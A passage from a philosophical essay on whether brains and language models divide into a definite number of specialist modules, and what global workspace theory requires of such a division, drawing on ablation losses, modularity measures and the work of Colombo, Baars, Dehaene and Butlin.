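| Part removed | Reading | Naming objects | Recognising faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 30% | 5% |
| Y | 25% | 70% | 10% |
| Z | 5% | 10% | 90% |

We might call a part a specialist if its removal destroys at least half of one ability and does only limited damage to the others. If the limit is 20%, the network has one specialist, Z. If it is 25%, there are two, and if it is 30%, there are three. The number of specialists depends on the limit we choose, as the number of modules depends on γ.

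The losses in the table don't depend on the threshold, however. Removing Z ruins face recognition and barely affects reading, whether or not we call Z a specialist. The threshold also stops mattering when the losses are far enough apart. Freezing GPT-2's copying module damaged copying so much more than freezing random heads did that any threshold between 5% and 90% leads to the same conclusion about the module's importance.

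The list of tasks is another choice. Evolutionary psychologists often start from the problems that human ancestors had to solve, and look for a mechanism that could have solved each one. Colombo doubts that researchers can identify those problems reliably, and worries that they will feel free to suppose a module for any problem they can imagine. Researchers who start from experiments also have to choose tasks. Colombo describes a study that scanned people during a set of cognitive tasks and found three functional networks, one each for reasoning, short-term memory and verbal processing. A set with no verbal tasks could hardly have revealed a verbal network, so the number of networks found depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose.

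Still, a list of tasks is less arbitrary than a value of γ, because people read and recognise faces whether or not a psychologist lists these abilities. Nothing comparable is true of γ = 1.5. The main problem, as with Baars's account of reading, is deciding how finely to divide the abilities, because the number of specialists may depend on this choice.

Colombo cites the view of Karl Friston and Cathy Price that no region is specialised by itself, because what it does depends on its connections with others. He concludes that it may be misguided to ask which module is necessary for a task, and that researchers should study how modules interact while people do it. If he is right, the losses in the table describe what happens when each part is removed from this particular network, and removing the same part from another network might cause different losses. The losses are still objective, because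 what each removal does in this network is a matter of fact.

Interventions therefore weaken, but do not quite refute, the premise that nothing else determines the division. They show which abilities can fail separately and which parts those abilities depend on. They yield a definite number of specialists only when the losses have clear gaps and nobody disputes the list of tasks. No one has shown this for a whole brain or a whole language model.

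### What global workspace theory needs

Global workspace theory might require an exact number of specialists, or merely several, or only processes distinct enough that sharing information between them makes a difference.

Global workspace theory doesn't need an exact number of specialists, and neither Baars nor Dehaene and colleagues gave one. None of the theory's predictions would change if the brain turned out to have 41 specialists instead of 40. The claim that the workspace has limited capacity doesn't require a count either. The capacity is limited relative to everything the rest of the system is processing, and that total is the same however we divide the rest.

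The theory says that there are several specialists, and this can hold even if the division is not unique, as long as every acceptable division has at least two. For people, that is easy to establish without a graph. People can lose their sight and still speak, or lose their speech and still see, so a division that treated vision and speech as one indivisible specialist would be wrong. "Many" is a stronger claim than "at least two", and a vague one, but the same kind of evidence can support it. Each further pair of abilities that can fail separately makes a small number less plausible, even if researchers never agree on the total.

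Distinct processes are the more basic requirement, because a broadcast matters only if it gives some process information that it didn't have. That condition concerns a relation between processes, so it doesn't need a partition. In the office, suppose A hears that a large customer has cancelled and announces it at the weekly meeting. The announcement matters if G didn't know, whether A belongs to a group of three or a group of six.

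The circular street of a hundred houses shows that a broadcast can matter even in a network with no unique division. Each household talks to three neighbours on either side, so news from one house takes 17 conversations to reach the house opposite, while a loudspeaker would deliver it at once. Suppose that trades change gradually around the street, from bakers through cooks and butchers to leather workers on the far side, and gradually back again. The street has no definite number of trades, and any boundary between bakers and cooks would be arbitrary. But a baker and a leather worker do different jobs and know different things, and the loudspeaker lets each use what the other knows.

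This weak requirement is close to the one Butlin and colleagues adopted in their indicators for AI systems. The theory also specifies the purpose of the division, which the purpose-relative view left open. The relevant processes are those that can work in parallel, supply information to the workspace and use what it broadcasts. To test for them, we would check whether information in one process is available to another without the workspace, which neither Q nor γ measures.

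Non-unique partitions do cause problems for some uses of the theory. Butlin and colleagues allow that a system with more independent and more differentiated modules might be a better candidate for consciousness. To apply that suggestion to two systems, researchers would have to compare how independent particular processes are, using the same tasks and interventions on both. Counting modules wouldn't work, because a change in edge weights or γ can double the count for a single system.

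Dehaene and colleagues' version of the theory is also more vulnerable than Baars's, because it gives each processor its own territory of cortex with dense local connections. It predicts stable cores, though it doesn't need a unique partition. If the good partitions of a detailed wiring map had almost no groups of neurons in common, as on the plain ring, that would count against territories with definite boundaries. It would not count against Baars's version, because he allows that a function may be spread widely through the cortex.

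The theory would be in serious trouble only if a system could acceptably be described as a single undivided group and none of its abilities could fail without the others failing too. A network built around one dense core might be like that. A broadcast in it would have no separate specialists to reach, even if a search split the core into seven modules with a fairly high Q.
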